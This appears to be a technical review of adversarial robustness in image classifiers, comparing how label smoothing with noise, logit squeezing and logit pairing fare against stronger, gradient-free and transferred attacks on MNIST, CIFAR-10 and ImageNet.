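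Gradient-free attacks test whether a result depends on backpropagated gradients. SPSA reduced the accuracy of Summers and Dinneen's network to 8.9%, far below the 34.4% under 20-step PGD, which is strong evidence that misleading gradients had weakened PGD. Transfer attacks serve a similar purpose, and one from an ordinary network reduced Fu and colleagues' network to 8.2%. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) relies on AutoAttack partly because it includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients and so makes inflated scores unlikely. But gradient-free attacks can also fail, so a combination of attacks is a better safeguard than any one of them. In Naseer and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests of Feature Scattering, a form of adversarial training that uses smoothed labels, accuracy was 59.1% under Square Attack alone and 40.8% under the minimum-distance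 attack FAB.

An adapted attack starts from a hypothesis about how a defence misleads existing attacks and tries to get around it. One such attack, Margin Decomposition, reduced the remaining 10.9% accuracy of Ma and colleagues' smoothed network to zero. Failure would have ruled out only the weakness the attack was designed to exploit, but its success shows that the network had no robust accuracy at 8/255, whatever the reason PGD failed. Summers and Dinneen's network was not tested with ODI or Margin Decomposition, so its 7.2% remains an upper bound on robust accuracy.

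## Label smoothing combined with noise: the claim to match adversarial training, and its re-tests

Label smoothing alone leaves almost no CIFAR-10 images robust against a strong enough attack, and noise augmentation alone brings only a moderate gain. In 2019 Shafahi and colleagues claimed that the two together do far better, and can match adversarial training on some datasets without any adversarial examples. They claimed the same for noise combined with logit squeezing, a training penalty on the size of the logits. When other groups tested logit squeezing with noise against stronger attacks, nearly all of its robustness disappeared. Nobody seems to have tested label smoothing with noise as thoroughly.

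### The MNIST experiments

Shafahi and colleagues trained MNIST networks at many settings and attacked each with 40 steps of white-box PGD from a random starting point, at the usual budget of 0.3. They ran the attack once on cross-entropy and once on the logit margin. Except where noted in the table, the networks without adversarial training had 400,000 weight updates.

| Training | $\alpha$ | $\sigma$ | PGD on cross-entropy | PGD on margin |
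|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing alone | 0.2, 0.75 or 0.95 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise alone | 0 | 0.3 | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Noise alone | 0 | 0.5 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Noise alone | 0 | 0.7 | 13.7% | 23.0% |
| Noise alone | 0 | 1.0 | 1.9% | 9.3% |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.1 | 15.6% | 17.9% |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.3 | 71.0% | 73.7% |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.5 | 76.8% | 79.6% |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 79.1% | 79.2% |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.3 | 74.0% | 75.5% |
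| Both, 2 million updates | 0.95 | 0.3 | 83.6% | 85.4% |
| Adversarial training | – | – | 93.2% | 93.9% |

Combining $\alpha = 0.2$ with $\sigma = 0.5$ gave 77% accuracy on the cross-entropy attack, whereas simply adding the two separate effects would give about 12%. The smoothing strength hardly mattered at $\sigma = 0.5$, where every value of $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.95 gave between 74% and 79%. Accuracy depended heavily on the noise level. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it rose from 16% at $\sigma = 0.1$ to 77% at 0.4 and 0.5, then fell to 66% at 0.7.

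The best result, 83.6%, took 2 million updates, while the same setting gave 60.7% after 100,000. Two million ordinary updates need as many passes through the network as about 49,000 updates of adversarial training against a 40-step attack, so the method loses some of its computational advantage as longer training improves its results. The best result was still almost ten points below that of adversarial training, and Shafahi and colleagues do not claim that the method matches adversarial training on MNIST.

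Logit squeezing behaved much the same way. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss,

$$L + \beta\,\|z\|_F$$

where $\|z\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared logits in a batch of training images. Without noise, a network with $\beta = 2$ reached only 64% clean accuracy and had 0% under attack. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the cross-entropy attack left 72.4% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 79.1% at $\beta = 2$. At $\beta = 10$ training broke down, and after 400,000 updates the network classified only 13% of clean images correctly, little better than guessing.

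The breakdown may occur because the penalty is on the norm of the logits, not its square, and so pushes small logits toward zero as strongly as large ones. Suppose $L$ is the cross-entropy summed over a batch of $B$ images with ten classes. When all logits are zero, the gradient of $L$ with respect to them has norm $\sqrt{0.9B}$. If $\beta$ is larger than that, the loss is lowest with every logit at zero, and the network learns nothing. With batches of 50 images, for instance, the limit would be 6.7, which is between $\beta = 5$, which still worked on MNIST, and $\beta = 10$, which did not. Label smoothing has no such limit, because the logit gap that minimizes its loss stays above zero for every $\alpha$ below 1. Shafahi and colleagues found that it rarely made training fail.

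### Why the two might help each other

Shafahi and colleagues explain the results with their linear estimate of robustness, the ratio of the logit gap to the gradient gap. On MNIST test images, noise alone widened the logit gap and slightly reduced the gradient gap. The gradient gap fell sharply, and the estimated robustness rose sharply, only when they combined noise with smoothing.

The gradient gap can fall because the two logit gradients get shorter or because they point in more similar directions. The L2 version of the gap shows this:

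$$\|g_y - g_i\|_2^2 = \|g_y\|_2^2 + \|g_i\|_2^2 - 2\,\|g_y\|_2\,\|g_i\|_2 \cos\theta$$

Here $g_y$ and $g_i$ are the gradients of the correct logit and a rival logit, and $\theta$ is the angle between them. Two gradients of length 10 differ by 14.1 if they are perpendicular, but by only 4.5 if their cosine is 0.9. When the gradients are aligned, an attacker who lowers the correct logit also lowers the rival. Smoothing with noise made the gradients shorter and more aligned, and larger $\alpha$ strengthened both effects.

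The alignment is weaker evidence than it seems. If a network adds the same function of the image to all ten logits, its predictions and the gaps between its logit gradients do not change, but the gradients share a common part and look more aligned. The smoothed loss does not penalise this common part, but logit squeezing does, because subtracting the mean from a set of logits never increases their norm. This may be why Shafahi and colleagues saw no rise in alignment for squeezing with noise. In that case the gradients shrank and the logit gap widened, which they thought gave squeezing a slight edge.

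They observed the fall in the gradient gap but did not derive it. The gradient penalty that comes from training on weak noise may explain it. An ordinary network can avoid most of that penalty by becoming very confident, but smoothing prevents this by holding the correct class's probability $p_y$ near the value in the label. If the nine logit gaps vary together, the penalty contains the factor $p_y(1-p_y)$, which is 0.15 for $\alpha = 0.2$, 0.25 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.12 for $\alpha = 0.95$, compared with 0.001 for an ordinary network with $p_y = 0.999$. The same noise therefore penalises steep logits more than a hundred times as heavily in the smoothed network, and by a similar amount at all three smoothing strengths, which fits the small effect of $\alpha$ on MNIST. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ is too strong for the formula to be accurate, but the smoothed loss is still lowest when every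 noisy copy of an image has the same logit gap.

Shafahi and colleagues explain a similar idea using the "manifold", the small part of image space where natural images lie. In their account, smoothing controls the logits only at training images, while adversarial images lie just off the manifold. Adding noise extends this control to the points around the manifold. They add that weak noise combines best with smoothing and protects better against FGSM, while strong noise extends the effect further from the manifold and protects better against PGD.

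Their CIFAR-10 results, with noise on the 0–255 scale, support the second part only in some cases. At $\alpha = 0.2$, raising $\sigma$ from 20 to 30 lowered accuracy under FGSM from 75% to 72% but raised it under PGD on cross-entropy from 31% to 38%. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the same change raised accuracy under PGD on cross-entropy from 43.0% to 53.9%, while accuracy under PGD on the margin went from 41.3% to 40.7%. The size of the noise also fits this account poorly, because noisy copies at $\sigma = 20$ and $\sigma = 30$ typically lie 4.3 and 6.5 from the original image in L2 distance, well outside the region the attacker can reach.

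An appendix reports that about 400 of the 1,024 neurons in the layer before the logits were inactive in the adversarially trained MNIST network. Smoothing with noise and squeezing with noise each deactivated roughly as many. But a network can have a similar number of inactive neurons to a robust network and still be easy to fool.

### The CIFAR-10 claim

The claim to match adversarial training depends mainly on results from CIFAR-10. Shafahi and colleagues trained 28-layer WideResNets with strong label smoothing or logit squeezing and with noise of $\sigma = 20$ or 30, about 0.08 or 0.12 on the 0–1 scale. They attacked the networks at 8/255 with FGSM and with 20 steps of PGD from a random start, and compared the results with those for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

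| Training | $\sigma$ | Updates | FGSM | PGD on cross-entropy | PGD on margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, $\alpha = 0.8$ | 30 | 320,000 | 74.7% | 43.5% | 43.0% |
| Smoothing, $\alpha = 0.95$ | 20 | 160,000 | 75.3% | 43.0% | 41.3% |
| Smoothing, $\alpha = 0.95$ | 30 | 160,000 | 64.8% | 53.9% | 40.7% |
| Smoothing, $\alpha = 0.95$ | 30 | 240,000 | 64.4% | 47.3% | 37.3% |
| Squeezing, $\beta = 10$ | 20 | 160,000 | 76.4% | 52.6% | 48.8% |
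| Squeezing, $\beta = 10$ | 30 | 160,000 | 72.1% | 52.3% | 49.7% |
| Adversarial training | – | 80,000 | 56.2% | 45.8% | 46.9% |

In their introduction, Shafahi and colleagues report accuracy against iterative attacks of about 50% for the regularized networks and about 47% for the adversarially trained one. For label smoothing, this advantage appears only under the attack on cross-entropy, and only at some settings. Under the more effective of the two PGD attacks, every network trained with smoothing and noise was less accurate than the adversarially trained one, while the two squeezed networks in the table were three or four points more accurate than it.

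These experiments include no CIFAR-10 network trained with smoothing alone or noise alone, so they don't show how much each contributed. Longer training also didn't reliably help, although it had helped on MNIST. With $\alpha = 0.95$ and $\sigma = 40$, doubling the training from 160,000 to 320,000 updates lowered accuracy under the margin attack from 35.9% to 19.3%.

One row in the appendix looks very odd, and Shafahi and colleagues don't discuss it. A network with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 30$ has 90.6% clean accuracy and about 34% under 20-step PGD, but 2% under FGSM. FGSM has the same perturbation budget, so at most 2% of the images can be robust. If the numbers are right, PGD missed adversarial examples for about a third of the test set. But the same network is at chance level (10%) under every transfer attack, which suggests a fault in the evaluation.

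On CIFAR-100, a network trained with squeezing and noise had 30.9% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 26.0% under 200, compared with 17.1% and 16.5% for adversarial training. But the adversarial training used only a two-step attack. All these attacks also used cross-entropy, although the margin loss had been more effective against squeezed networks on CIFAR-10.

### Do the checks rule out gradient masking?

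Shafahi and colleagues knew that their results might come from masked gradients, and they ran several checks on one CIFAR-10 network, trained with squeezing at $\beta = 10$ and noise at $\sigma = 30$. The most informative was a longer PGD attack on the margin:

| Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 49.7% |
| 40 | 45.3% |
| 100 | 42.4% |
| 400 | 41.6% |
| 1,000 | 40.9% |

They write that more steps do not greatly affect robustness, but they also concede that this network is less robust than the adversarially trained one against strong attacks. The squeezed network's lead was gone after 40 steps. Its nine-point loss is large compared with the 0.1 points that the adversarially trained network tested by Summers and Dinneen lost between 20 and 1,000 steps.

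Accuracy levels off towards the end, which suggests that more steps of the same kind would reduce it little further, though a different attack might. Shafahi and colleagues also tried random restarts with the cross-entropy loss, and accuracy fell from 52.3% with one run to 49.9% with nine. They did not report combining restarts with the margin loss and 1,000 steps, and none of these checks covered a label-smoothed network.

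In another check, they raised the attacker's budget until it was effectively unlimited. Accuracy was 14.5% at a budget of 50/255, 2.1% at 100/255, 0.2% at 150/255 and 0% at 255/255. Athalye and colleagues recommend this test because an attack with no effective limit should always succeed, so one that fails is broken. Passing is much weaker evidence that the attack works well, because beyond a budget of about 128/255 the attacker can turn every image grey, and even a poor attack could bring accuracy to 0%. A network can pass this test and still have adversarial examples within 8/255 that PGD cannot find.

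They also plotted the loss around eight images along two random directions, changing each pixel by up to 10/255 in each direction. The surfaces looked smooth, but in a space of 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular direction an attacker might need. The random change at the edge of the plot moves the image only about 0.04 towards a given flat boundary, whereas a well-aimed signed step at 8/255 moves it about 1.4. The network had also trained on random noise three times as strong as the changes along either axis, which should make the loss look smooth in random directions whether or not the network is robust.

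A second set of plots replaced one random direction with the sign of the gradient, and the loss rose steeply along it. The gradient was therefore at least somewhat useful for attacks, which was already clear because PGD had cut accuracy from 90% to about 50%. But a plot along the gradient's direction cannot show whether adversarial examples exist for the images on which PGD failed.

### Stronger attacks on squeezing and clean logit pairing

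Logit squeezing comes from Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow's *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). Their main idea was to add a penalty on the difference between two images' logits, $\lambda\,\|f(x) - f(x')\|_2^2$, where $f(x)$ is the vector of logits for image $x$. For comparison, they tried pairing random clean images, which usually belong to different classes. To their surprise, this "clean logit pairing" gave high accuracy under attack on MNIST and SVHN.

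The penalty pushes the logits of different images closer together, even those of a cat and a truck. Since the average squared difference between two random draws is twice their variance, this in effect shrinks the spread of the logits over the dataset. Kannan and colleagues suspected that smaller logits caused the gain in robustness. They tested this by penalising the size of the logits directly, which worked better than pairing on MNIST. Their best results with clean pairing also relied on Gaussian noise during training.

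Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested both methods against a much stronger attack. They trained their own networks, with noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ on MNIST and 0.06 on CIFAR-10, because Kannan and colleagues had not released theirs. They searched for the most damaging combination of step size and number of steps, then repeated the attack from many random starting points on 1,000 test images.

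| Dataset and budget | Training | Default PGD | Tuned PGD | Tuned PGD, many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Clean pairing and noise | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Squeezing and noise | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Clean pairing and noise | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Squeezing and noise | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
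| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

On MNIST, the default attack takes 40 steps of 0.01, while the tuned attack takes 200 steps of about 0.2, so a single step can cover two thirds of the perturbation budget. The tuned attack uses 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10.

The MNIST result bears directly on Shafahi and colleagues' claims. Their network with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ kept 72.4% accuracy under 40-step PGD, and Mosbach and colleagues' squeezed network, with the same amount of noise, kept 70.6% under an attack of the same length. The two networks look similar, but a better search fooled Mosbach and colleagues' network on 95% of images. Shafahi and colleagues' paper appeared a year later and does not mention this result.

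It also undermines the linear estimate. Shafahi and colleagues had computed the ratio of logit gap to gradient gap for logit squeezing on MNIST at these same settings, and had taken its rise as a sign of robustness. If their network is as vulnerable as its counterpart, its logits must be flat at the clean image and change quickly elsewhere within the perturbation budget.

Mosbach and colleagues' plots show the same problem. Around MNIST images, the loss of the clean-pairing network had many local maxima, where an attack that takes small steps uphill gets stuck. Mosbach and colleagues also recorded the final loss of all 10,000 runs for individual images. A loss above $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$ means the image is misclassified, because the correct class has a probability below 0.1 and one of the other nine classes must have a higher one. For some images, only a small share of the starting points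 led to such a loss, so the nine restarts that Shafahi and colleagues used could easily miss them. On CIFAR-10, the loss of the squeezed network also had local maxima around some images, although Mosbach and colleagues plotted it along random directions, as Shafahi and colleagues had done.

On CIFAR-10 the evidence is less direct. Mosbach and colleagues tested at a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one, where even adversarial training kept only 6.7% accuracy, so a network could fail this test and still have decent robustness at 8/255. They also used a smaller network and weaker noise than Shafahi and colleagues. Their results are still relevant because the ranking changed, with squeezing 11 points ahead of adversarial training under the default attack and five points behind under the strongest. The comparison also casts doubt on the unlimited attack, in which Shafahi and colleagues' squeezed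 network still had 14.5% accuracy at 50/255. It is hard to believe that a network trained without adversarial examples would keep more accuracy at 50/255 than an adversarially trained one does at 16/255, even allowing for its larger size. The attack probably missed adversarial examples that existed for some of those images.

Gradient-free attacks gave mixed results. SPSA left the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy, which alone would have suggested considerable robustness. *Square Attack* (2019), which introduced the attack of that name, tested the networks that Mosbach and colleagues had released. On MNIST, one run with at most 20,000 queries per image left 2.6% accuracy for squeezing, lower than PGD with 10,000 restarts, and 6.1% for clean pairing. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, it left 7.2% for squeezing and 0.2% for clean pairing. Two other gradient-free attacks, Bandits and SignHunter,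 left 37.3% and 65.7% on the squeezed MNIST network. Square Attack changes a whole block of pixels at once instead of following an estimated gradient, which may be why the local maxima obstructed it less.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues' main method, adversarial logit pairing, pairs each clean image with an adversarial version of it. It needs adversarial examples during training, so it is not a low-compute substitute for adversarial training. It is relevant here because much of its effect also comes from shrinking the logits.

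Summers and Dinneen showed this with a short argument. Write each logit as a common scale $\gamma$ times some value $\ell$. The penalty for a clean logit and its adversarial counterpart is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\gamma^2\,(\ell - \tilde{\ell})^2$$

which training can always lower by reducing $\gamma$, even if the network responds to the attack in the same way as before. On CIFAR-10, adversarial logit pairing cut the variance of the logits from 8.31 to 4.02. When they added logit squeezing to ordinary adversarial training, it produced slightly more than half of the improvement that pairing had given under 10-step PGD. Adding squeezing on top of pairing only made things worse.

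Kannan and colleagues reported their largest gain on ImageNet. Adversarial logit pairing kept 27.9% accuracy under targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong class, at a budget of 16/255. Their version of adversarial training kept 3.9%. Their attacks used at most 10 steps. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD on the released network for up to 1,000 steps. Targeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen class for 98.6% of images. Untargeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The loss surface near some images was bumpier and lower than that of an ordinary network, so the attack needed more steps, but it eventually succeeded about as often as on the ordinary network.

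Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released. The 27.9% and the 0.6% therefore come from different networks. Mosbach and colleagues later attacked another released network, which had been fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Its accuracy was 31.8% under the default attack and 3.6% under theirs.

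Some robustness remained on smaller datasets. Under Mosbach and colleagues' strongest attack on MNIST, adversarial logit pairing kept between 85.7% and 89.9% accuracy, depending on how they combined it with adversarial training, while adversarial training alone kept about 88%. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the best version kept 10.7%, compared with 7.3% for the best network with adversarial training alone. Summers and Dinneen also found that the gains on small datasets held up against 1,000-step attacks. Mosbach and colleagues did not settle whether the few extra points were real or came from a distorted loss surface. Most of the robustness probably came from the adversarial examples in training, because clean pairing and squeezing had almost none without them.

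### The missing tests of label smoothing with noise

Lee and colleagues give the strongest published verdict on label smoothing with noise, concluding that the combination does not increase robustness. They evaluated defences on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a reduced ImageNet. They report a drop of up to 32%, but this is the largest among several false defences, so it does not show the combination's remaining accuracy at any particular attack budget.

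Reviewers for ICLR 2019, a major machine learning conference, had raised the same suspicion about Shafahi and colleagues' paper. Li (2020) reports in *Adversarial Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, his personal reading notes, that they offered evidence of possible gradient masking and that the paper was withdrawn. Li thought the reviewers were unfair and overconfident, but still advised reading the paper critically.

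No published test seems to have applied AutoAttack, or an attack adapted to the defence, to a network trained with label smoothing and noise but no adversarial examples. The MNIST figures of 71% to 84% come from single 40-step attacks. Squeezing with noise did just as well under that attack but fell to 5% under a stronger one, so there is little reason to trust the smoothing figures. They could still be right, because smoothing acts on the logits somewhat differently from squeezing and its loss surface might be easier to search.

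On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best upper bounds on robust accuracy are 37% to 43% for the strongly smoothed networks with $\sigma = 20$ or 30, from 20-step attacks, and 40.9% for the one squeezed network attacked with 1,000 steps. The true values could be far lower. Output-diversified initialization, which starts the attack from points with varied logits, lowered the figure for Fu and colleagues' smoothed network from 74% to almost zero, and it would be an obvious attack to try here. Some robustness to smaller perturbations would probably survive, because Ford and colleagues found a moderate gain from noise alone under 100-step PGD. On CIFAR-100, the strongest attack tried against squeezing with noise was 200 steps of PGD on cross-entropy. None of these studies tested either combination on Fashion-MNIST.

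## Attacks transferred from other networks

A transfer attack computes adversarial examples on another network, without using the target's gradients. A defence that works only by misleading gradient attacks should therefore fail against it. If transferred examples reduce the target's accuracy more than a white-box attack does within the same perturbation limit, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples, because an attacker with full access could have used the same images. However, high accuracy under transfer is weak evidence of robustness, because a transfer attack can fail when the source and target make different mistakes.

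The label-smoothed CIFAR-10 network of Fu and colleagues clearly fails this test. Its accuracy was 74.8% under white-box PGD but only 8.2% on PGD examples transferred from an ordinarily trained network. For about two thirds of the test images, the white-box attack therefore failed to find an adversarial example even though one existed within the budget. FGSM also worked better by transfer, reducing accuracy to 50.3%, compared with 67.2% for the white-box version.

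### Conflicting results on CIFAR-10

Two other studies found much higher accuracy under transfer:

| Study | Source | Attack | Smoothed target | Adversarially trained target | Undefended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Ordinary | PGD | 8.2% | 85.2% | – |
| Summers and Dinneen | Ordinary | PGD, 10 steps | 66.7% | 69.8% | 26.8% |
| Summers and Dinneen | Label-smoothed | PGD, 10 steps | 67.3% | 69.1% | 32.0% |
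| Summers and Dinneen | Adversarially trained | PGD, 10 steps | 75.6% | 58.0% | 75.1% |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Adversarially trained | PGD, 7 steps | 73.2% (with noise) | 64.4% | – |

The transferred attacks were weaker than white-box PGD against the undefended network. Five steps of white-box PGD reduce its accuracy to zero, but it still scores 26.8% on adversarial examples from an ordinary source network. Relative to clean accuracy, the undefended network loses 69% of its correct answers under the transferred attack, the smoothed network loses 23% and the adversarially trained network loses 8%.

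When the source is adversarially trained, smoothing gives almost no advantage, with the undefended network scoring 75.1% and the smoothed one 75.6%. Summers and Dinneen also tried two sources that combined adversarial training with logit pairing or other logit regularizers, and the two targets' scores were again within half a point of each other. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that training the source against very small perturbations made its examples transfer better, but training against larger ones made them transfer worse.

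Shafahi and colleagues report a black-box score of 73% against attacks transferred from Mądry and colleagues' public adversarially trained network. This result is undermined because an undefended network can score about as much against that kind of source, and they did not include one for comparison.

Shafahi and colleagues' comparison with adversarial training is also unfair. They took the adversarially trained network's accuracy of about 64% from Mądry and colleagues' paper, where the attacks came from an independently trained copy of the target, and attacks transfer more easily between similarly trained networks. When Summers and Dinneen switched from an ordinary source network to an adversarially trained one, the adversarially trained target's accuracy fell by 12 points and the smoothed target's rose by nine, which reversed their ranking. Higher clean accuracy also accounts for almost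 two thirds of the nine-point lead that Shafahi and colleagues report for their network.

The smoothing strength $\alpha$ made little difference in their experiments. With noise of $\sigma = 20$ on the 0–255 scale, accuracy under transferred attacks was 73.7% at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 73.2% at $\alpha = 0.95$. Doubling the noise at $\alpha = 0.95$ lowered it to 65.8%, and clean accuracy fell by most of the same amount. They did not test smoothing alone or noise alone on CIFAR-10, so the contribution of each is unclear.

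### Why one smoothed network kept 8% and another 67%

Noise cannot explain the gap between the results of Fu and colleagues and those of Summers and Dinneen, since neither group trained its smoothed networks with noise. Both also used an ordinary source network for the attacks. Their experiments differed in architecture, attack details and possibly smoothing strength.

The number of attack steps probably explains little of the difference. A single FGSM step reduced the accuracy of Fu and colleagues' network to 50.3%. When Summers and Dinneen extended their attack to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell only from 67.3% to 60.8%. The 67.3% matches their test with a smoothed source network, so they apparently did not run the longer attack from an ordinary one. The perturbation budgets, 8/255 (0.031) and 0.03, are too close to matter.

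Fu and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.9$. Summers and Dinneen do not give the smoothing strength for their transfer tests, but they probably also smoothed strongly, because the network's 41.7% accuracy under white-box PGD is about the best they obtained by varying the strength. On MNIST, Shafahi and colleagues found that raising $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.95 without noise lowered accuracy under transferred PGD from 29.3% to 19.8%. A difference in strength could explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to account for 58 points.

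Architecture may matter more. Fu and colleagues used 34-layer WideResNets, while Summers and Dinneen used 18-layer residual networks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests at 8/255, PGD examples from one kind of ordinary source network fooled undefended targets on 71% to 93% of images, depending on the target's architecture. If the WideResNets share more of their mistakes, an undefended one might have scored close to zero in Fu and colleagues' test, and the smoothed network's 8.2% would then mean that smoothing gave almost no protection. Fu and colleagues did not test an undefended target, so this is a guess.

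A third result, from Zhang and colleagues, is closer to that of Fu and colleagues. Examples from an ordinary 18-layer residual network fooled a smoothed VGG-16, a different convolutional architecture, 72.3% of the time. They do not state the budget for this test, but an undefended VGG-16 was fooled 71.4% of the time at 8/255, and the success rates of targeted attacks on the two networks also match closely. Smoothing therefore seems to have given this target no protection. Examples from a better source, trained with a penalty on the derivatives of the logits and with sharpness-aware minimization, fooled it 96.9% of the time. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

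Both of the conflicting studies include a network that scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones. One of Fu and colleagues' targets, trained with a form of adversarial training called TRADES, scored 88.6% on transferred PGD examples and 84.9% on clean images. Summers and Dinneen's most heavily regularized network scored 71.5% on transferred examples and 68.5% on clean images. An attack should not make images easier to classify, so the clean and transfer tests may have used different images or different training runs. These discrepancies are only three or four points, far too small to explain the gap between 8% and 67%.

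Summers and Dinneen suggest that smoothing resists transferred attacks because it makes adversarial examples harder to find. That could be true when the source network is smoothed, but not when it is ordinary, because the attacker then never searches the smoothed network's loss surface. In that case the two networks must get different perturbed images wrong. How much they differ seems to vary with the dataset. On CIFAR-100, again with an ordinary source, the smoothed target scored 37.0% and the undefended one 33.3%, a lead of less than four points, compared with 40 on CIFAR-10.

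### Attackers who can query the target

The 60.8% accuracy after the 1,000-step transfer attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. White-box PGD with the same number of steps reduced accuracy to 7.2%, so most of the images still classified correctly after the transfer attack have adversarial examples. SPSA, which only needs to query the network, reduced accuracy to 8.9%, so an attacker with query access can find these examples without the network's weights.

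Summers and Dinneen conclude that label smoothing is still useful as a black-box defence. Their SPSA result limits this conclusion to attackers who cannot query the target, or who see only the predicted class, not the scores that SPSA needs. SPSA is slow, however, taking roughly half a minute per image.

Logit squeezing with noise shows the same contrast on MNIST. Shafahi and colleagues trained a network this way, with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, and its accuracy against transferred PGD was 89.5%. Mosbach and colleagues trained a similar network, and its accuracy under Square Attack was 2.6%.

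### Smoothing and noise separately on MNIST

Shafahi and colleagues tested each technique separately on MNIST. They generated the attacks on an ordinary source network, targeting the logit margin, with the usual perturbation budget of 0.3. All the networks without adversarial training were trained for 400,000 updates.

| Training | $\alpha$ | $\sigma$ | Transferred FGSM | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
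| Smoothing alone | 0.2 | 0 | 23.9% | 29.3% |
| Smoothing alone | 0.75 | 0 | 15.9% | 21.3% |
| Smoothing alone | 0.95 | 0 | 16.8% | 19.8% |
| Noise alone | 0 | 0.3 | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| Noise alone | 0 | 0.5 | 87.6% | 89.7% |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.1 | 59.1% | 63.7% |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.3 | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.5 | 87.8% | 89.5% |
| Adversarial training | – | – | 96.1% | 96.8% |

Nearly all the resistance to transferred attacks comes from the noise. Adding smoothing raises accuracy under transferred PGD by about five points at $\sigma = 0.3$ and gives no gain at $\sigma = 0.5$, but under white-box PGD at $\sigma = 0.5$ it raises accuracy from 11.8% to 76.8%. If smoothing had removed the adversarial examples of so many images, fewer transferred examples might also succeed, and adversarial training's score shows that there was room for improvement. The lack of any gain at $\sigma = 0.5$ suggests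 that smoothing mainly made the white-box search harder. This isn't proof, because examples from an ordinary network may not be the ones that smoothing removes.

A failed transfer attack can make a network look more robust than it is. The network trained on noise alone had 89.7% accuracy under transferred attacks, although at least 88% of the test images had adversarial examples within the budget. A perturbation designed for another network is probably closer to random noise for this one than to a worst case, and this network had trained on noise with a standard deviation larger than the attacker's per-pixel budget.

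### Label-smoothed networks as sources

An attacker can also train the source network with label smoothing. Zhang and colleagues did this with 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked four undefended targets. The table gives the share of images on which the attack succeeded at 8/255, averaged over three training runs. The strength $s$ is the total weight taken from the correct class.

| Source | Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 |
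|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | PGD | 79.9% | 71.4% | 80.1% | 93.0% |
| Smoothed, $s = 0.1$ | PGD | 47.5% | 44.8% | 47.6% | 61.8% |
| Smoothed, $s = 0.5$ | PGD | 50.7% | 46.8% | 50.6% | 63.4% |
| Ordinary | AutoAttack | 62.9% | 54.5% | 64.8% | 80.5% |
| Smoothed, $s = 0.1$ | AutoAttack | 54.3% | 49.7% | 56.0% | 69.4% |

Under PGD, smoothing the source network lowers the success rate by 25 to 33 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attacked commercial image-recognition services with examples from larger networks at 16/255. Smoothing the source again reduced success, from 52.2% to 33.6% on Alibaba's service and from 53.8% to 43.0% on Baidu's. It made little difference on Amazon's, where few examples worked anyway.

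They explain transfer mainly by two properties. One is how similar the gradients of the source and the target are, measured by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\frac{\nabla_x L_{\text{source}} \cdot \nabla_x L_{\text{target}}}{\|\nabla_x L_{\text{source}}\|_2\,\|\nabla_x L_{\text{target}}\|_2}$$

The other property is the smoothness of the source, which Zhang and colleagues measure by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of its loss with respect to the pixels. A smaller value means the gradient changes less as the pixels change. If the source's gradient also points in a direction that raises the target's loss, and keeps roughly the same direction over the whole perturbation, an attack on the source is likely to work on the target. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the chance of transfer that rises with both properties. In regressions on their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255,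 the two properties together explained between 77% and 91% of the variation in success.

Label smoothing makes the loss smoother, but it lowers the average cosine similarity between the network's loss gradients and those of an ordinary VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.047. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to the changed labels, since two networks trained on different data should have less similar gradients. The drop in similarity evidently outweighs the gain in smoothness.

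Another cause is probably that PGD often fails on the smoothed source. Zhang and colleagues define a successful transfer as one that fools both networks, so an attack that fails on the source does not count. AutoAttack should fool the source more often, and it raises the success rate from smoothed sources by 5 to 8 points. It also lowers the rate from ordinary sources by 13 to 17 points, which narrows the gap more. The remaining difference of 5 to 11 points is about as large as the variation between training runs.

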